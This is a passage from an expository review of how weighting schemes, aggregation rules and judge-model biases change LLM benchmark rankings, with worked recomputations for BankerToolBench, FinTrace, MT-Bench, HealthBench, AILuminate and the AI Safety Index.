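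Fan and colleagues also tried the importance weights that come with PointRubric. These lowered the share of perfectly ranked groups in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. But they defined the correct order by the number of criteria each answer meets, so the test penalises any weights that make one important criterion count for more than two minor ones. The results therefore don't show that the weights misrepresent what people value.

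### When the formula hardly matters

Several experiments found that the choice of formula made almost no difference. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, held the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how the scores were combined. The figures are again percentages of pairs in which the preferred answer won:

| Method of combining scores | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
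|---|---|---|
| Weighted list | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| Criteria grouped in a hierarchy | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| List, with correlated criteria weighted less | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| Hierarchy, with correlated criteria weighted less | 72.5 | 71.3 |

No alternative was consistently better than Qian and colleagues' list, including the scheme for correlated criteria that gained 1.7 points in Yang and colleagues' tests. The baselines probably explain much of the difference, because Qian and colleagues' list already weighted each criterion from 1 to 5 for importance, whereas Yang and colleagues started from equal weights. Once a rubric has sensible weights, adjusting them further may achieve little.

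Even equal weights can be adequate. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, used rubrics to choose documents for Tencent's Yuanbao search engine, and compared the results with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs of document sets:

| Rubric | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| Equal weights | 79.0% |
| Criteria from one language model instead of three | 77.7% |
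| No detailed sub-criteria | 74.3% |
| No criteria for faults | 72.8% |
| No rubric | 68.7% |

Using equal weights lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, or about six pairs, while leaving out faults lowered it by 6.5 points. Removing a criterion is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so weights do matter if they are wrong enough. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) raised judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% by removing criteria that separated answers without favouring the ones people preferred. Length, for example, may distinguish many pairs even though the longer answer wins only about half of them.

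Chen and colleagues' graph-structured rubrics improved grades more than rankings, partly because they raised some answers from a 4 to a 5. This was right for answers with a reference grade of 5 but wrong for some with a reference grade of 4. In choosing between two answers, their method beat the best alternative by 0.8 points on one benchmark and by 0.3 on another, where its results varied by about 0.5 points from run to run. Two checklist methods left 20 to 35% of pairs tied but were right more often on the pairs they did decide. As in HUMAINE, when a method decides more pairs, the additional ones tend to be difficult.

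### Conflicts and close candidates

Apart from breaking ties created by a cut-off or rounding, changing the weights can affect a comparison only when each answer is better on some criterion, so the share of such pairs limits how much reweighting can do. In HUMAINE, at least 78% of comparisons come out the same under any positive weights. In TradeoffBench, the criteria conflict in 32% of pairs, so the choice of weights could affect a larger share.

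Correlated criteria can make weights either less or more important. If all the criteria tend to favour the same answer, conflicts are rare and almost any weights produce much the same ranking. If three criteria measure one quality and a fourth measures another, equal weights count the first quality three times. If the second quality deserves more weight, correcting the weights changes the order when the two qualities conflict. A developer can check for correlation by counting how often each pair of criteria favours the same answer.

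With weights from 1 to 3, as in ResearcherBench, an answer can outscore another only if it wins more than a third as many criteria as it loses. Changing the weights should therefore affect the ranking least when a strong model competes with a weak one, and most when the answers are similar in quality.

Small changes in scoring had larger effects in training, which often compares similar answers from the same model. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on groups of eight answers. Averaged over three runs, its WritingBench score, as graded by a critic model, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 when they used log-odds as rewards and to 52.2 when they limited the log-odds. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model, whose length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.7% before training to 19.1% with equal weights and 23.5% with importance weights. The win rate of the stronger Qwen3-4B rose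 from 42.1% to 43.7% with equal weights and 46.4% with importance weights. Similar answers may not be the only reason for these gains, since training repeats any bias in the scores over thousands of updates, whereas a ranking applies it once.

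## Published rankings recomputed under other scoring rules

Benchmark authors who keep the individual verdicts behind a leaderboard can recompute it under another scoring rule without regrading. Such checks were published for two financial benchmarks in 2026, and the rankings barely changed. The few models that changed places had similar scores.

### New weights for the same verdicts

In *BankerToolBench* (2026), Lau, Dücker and colleagues gave nine models 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a merger model in Excel. Each task has a rubric with an average of 150 pass/fail criteria. Bankers weighted each criterion 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). A model's score is the weighted percentage of criteria it passes, averaged over the tasks.

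Lau and colleagues replaced the four weights with three other sets. Separately, they tripled the weights in each of the rubrics' six categories, one category at a time:

| Change | Kendall's tau with the published ranking | Pairs that changed places |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.944 | 1 of 36 |
| Weights of 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1 | None |
| Weights of 1, 9, 25, 100 | 1 | None |
| Technical correctness or internal consistency tripled | 1 | None |
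| Client readiness, instruction following, transparency or risk tripled | 0.944 | 1 of 36 |

The same two models changed places each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was third with 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 was fourth with 53.2%. Other reasonable rules would also reverse them. For example, Claude would win a head-to-head vote in which each task counts once, because it scored higher on 54% of the tasks. The order also depends on which tasks are included. Gemini led by 6.4 points on the 37 financial modelling tasks but trailed by 8.8 on the 27 tasks that produced client and marketing materials. About five more client-materials tasks with similar results would have put Claude ahead.

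A larger change is to count a deliverable only when it passes every critical criterion. GPT-5.4 then succeeds on 2% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on none, and the other seven models on 1%. This rule never contradicts the published order, but it ties 21 of the 36 pairs of models.

An automated judge built on Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave the verdicts, and it matched the consensus of human bankers on 88.2% of 1,356 criteria. To test how much its errors affect the ranking, Lau and colleagues randomly changed verdicts at the error rates they had measured and recomputed the ranking 500 times. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 kept the first two places every time, while Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped places in 6.8% of runs. But the simulation treats errors as independent, so they mostly cancel out over thousands of criteria. It can't show what would happen if the judge, a Google model, favoured the work of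 Google's Gemini.

Recomputing a ranking from the same verdicts cannot show that its order is right. To test the order, Lau and colleagues asked bankers to compare two models' work on the same task without knowing which model had produced it. When the bankers had a preference between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, whose average scores are 27 points apart, they chose the higher-scoring model 97.8% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are five points apart, they did so 75.9% of the time. These results come from only 48 and 30 comparisons, but they suggest that the scores are much more reliable for large differences in quality than for small ones.

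### Why close models change places

In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) graded how well 13 models used financial data tools to answer 800 questions. A program calculated three of the nine metrics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the other six from 1 to 5. The overall score is the average of all nine metrics, with Claude's grades first divided by 5.

Cao and colleagues dropped each metric in turn, replaced the mean with the median, and gave the calculated and judged metrics equal total weight. Tau never fell below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs changed places. The published averages show which pairs these were:

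| Change | Pair that changed places | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Step efficiency dropped | Kimi-2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.643 and 0.639 |
| Use of information dropped, or progress dropped | Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.589 and 0.585 |
| Choice of tools dropped | GPT-5-mini and OSS-120B | 0.572 and 0.559 |
| Median, or equal weight for calculated and judged metrics | Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.589 and 0.585 |

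Dropping one metric can reverse the order of two models only if their averages are close. A model's total lead over nine metrics is nine times its lead in the average, and the order reverses only if the leader's advantage on the dropped metric is larger than that total. Kimi-2.5 leads Qwen3.5-397B by 0.004 in the average, or 0.036 in total, and its advantage on step efficiency is 0.073, so dropping that metric puts Qwen ahead. GPT-5.4, in third place, leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.049, or 0.44 in total. Its largest advantage on any metric is 0.23, so dropping any one metric cannot reverse their order. Two models' scores on a metric can differ by at most 1, so dropping one metric can never reverse a lead of more than 1/9, or about 0.11, in the average.

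The checks cover only moderate changes. Ranking the 13 models only by whether their final answers are correct reverses 12 pairs and lowers tau to 0.67. GPT-5.4 replaces Claude Opus 4.6 in first place, and OSS-120B rises from eleventh to sixth. Ranking by efficiency alone puts the weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, first, because it made few tool calls and so wasted none. A buyer who cares mainly about correct answers should therefore use the ranking by correctness, however stable the overall ranking is.

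### Replacing or correcting the judge

Cao and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grade the same work. Its grades were quite different. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's average for correct answers fell from 2.65 to 1.93. But only two pairs changed places, giving a tau of 0.949. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had originally graded its own work, dropped from second to third, behind GPT-5.4.

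Their comparison with human graders is weaker evidence. The human graders' average scores put three of the models in the expected order, but a different pair of people graded each model, so differences in strictness between the pairs could have produced that order. The two people who graded GPT-5.4's final answers gave the same answers averages of 3.2 and 2.4. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5.4's overall average (2.8) and the next model's (2.5).

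Correcting for a judge's biases changed a ranking more than any of these checks did. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench. They combined a Bradley-Terry model for its choices between answers with a many-facet Rasch model for its scores. They then added terms for biases that could affect a choice:

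| Bias | Estimate | Printed 95% interval | Effect between two equally good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | The answer shown first wins 46% of the time |
| Length | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | An answer one standard deviation longer wins 54% |
| Same provider as the judge | +0.411 | None | The judge's relative wins 60% |

The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a tau of 0.80, so about one pair in ten switched order. Katoch and colleagues conclude that collecting more judgements in the same way would not remove the disagreement. For instance, Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, so a preference for the second answer would have helped it regardless of the number of comparisons.

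It is less certain that the corrections are right. The printed interval for position bias includes zero, although the article treats the bias as established. The interval may contain a misprint, because an upper end of −0.076 would make it symmetrical around the estimate, like the interval for length. The article gives no interval for the same-provider effect. If GPT-4 was the only judge, its verdicts can't be used to tell whether it favoured OpenAI's models or those models were better. The correction also raised the models from the judge's provider the most, whereas removing favouritism alone would lower them.

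A simulation avoids some of these problems because the true order is known. Katoch and colleagues simulated 30 models under six ways of choosing which models to compare. Scores made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the data, and the rest were choices between pairs. They ran 50 trials of each combination. In almost all settings, their method needed fewer judgements to recover the true order than win rates or average scores did. Its advantage was largest when some models were compared much more often than others or mostly with particular opponents. In those settings, win rates and average scores stopped improving well short of the true order. The simulation supports correcting for bias when the statistical model describes the biases well, but it can't show that the corrected MT-Bench ranking is closer to the truth.

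### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI's HealthBench applies physicians' criteria to replies in 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it, and *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) puts the number of criteria at 48,562. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the net points earned divided by the positive points available, as in Autorubric.

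OpenAI checked the grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that many conversations share. It measured agreement by macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with and the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict.

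GPT-4.1 originally scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 on a sample of the same data. Physicians scored 0.672 when *MeditronFO* (2026) compared them with one another. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, but this is a modest standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so when they disagree there is no majority. The physicians also judged only whether a reply met each criterion, so the check doesn't test the points assigned to each criterion.

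It also doesn't show whether another grader would rank the models in the same order. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B, which was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation but stricter on criteria shared across conversations, so subtracting a constant can't make the two graders' scores comparable. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into some answers and had three models from different families grade pairs of answers. All three agreed on the result, counting a tie as a result, for only about 38% of the pairs.

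Averages over many conversations are more stable than judgments of single pairs. On *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, switching to a stricter grader lowered the share of criteria met for each of the 11 models tested. GPT-5.2 stayed first, but the order below it changed somewhat.

The newer HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, and its score also adjusts for the length of the answer (*InclusionMed*, 2026). This makes it harder to gain points by writing more, but the ranking depends on both the rubric and the size of the adjustment.

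### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. A combination of safety models, which MLCommons fine-tuned for the task, decides whether each response to a hazardous prompt violates a written standard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes how the percentage of violations becomes a grade, both overall and for each type of hazard. The comparison is with a reference system, which combines the results of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters:

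| Grade | Violations compared with the reference system |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good or Excellent | Fewer than half as many |

Suppose the reference system violates the standard in 4% of its responses. Systems with violation rates of 2.1% and 5.9% both get a Good, while one with 6.1% gets a Fair. The same thresholds apply to every system, so a better grade always means a lower measured violation rate. But the rate counts every violation equally, so a user might prefer a system with a worse grade if its violations are less serious.

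A system's grade can also fall even when its behaviour hasn't changed. If a new reference system has a violation rate of 3%, a system that stays at 5% drops from Good to Fair. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports MLCommons' warnings that the grades are relative and that models' responses vary from run to run, which could move a system near a threshold into another grade.

The grades alone are not enough to recompute the ranking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models received "Very Good" or "Good". Ordering the models within either group would require their violation rates. The grades also describe ordinary use. MLCommons now has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, and every model tested with jailbreak prompts became less safe. If some models' safety falls more than others', the order under attack may differ from the order in ordinary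 use.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of answers. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

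The published domain letters allow a partial recomputation, which reverses one of the 36 pairs:

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F |
| Current harms | C− | C− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− |
| Information sharing | D | D |
| Average of the letters | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Published score | 0.88 | 0.87 |

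Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are at least as high as Z.ai's in every domain and higher in at least one, so Alibaba Cloud would rank higher under any positive domain weights applied to the letters. Z.ai can still rank higher in the index, as it does, because converting each average to a letter discards part of it. The Institute appears to round down, since an overall score of 2.66 earns a C+ although a B− starts at 2.7. An F can therefore stand for any average below 0.7. A difference of 0.01 is too small to show which company is safer.

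Anthropic's first place is much more secure. It scores 2.66 to OpenAI's 2.28 and leads in every domain except risk assessment. Both companies have a C+ in risk assessment, so OpenAI's lead there is less than 0.4 if the domain letters are also rounded down. Even with a lead of 0.4, and with the other domains weighted equally, OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment counted for more than half of the total.

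The Future of Life Institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't recompute the domain scores using medians instead of means, correct for a strict expert, or check for stochastic dominance. A strict expert has little effect on how companies compare within a domain if everyone who graded that domain graded all nine companies. Strictness can still distort comparisons between domains, because different experts graded different domains. The index describes existential safety as the industry's weakest domain, but stricter grading could account for part of that result.
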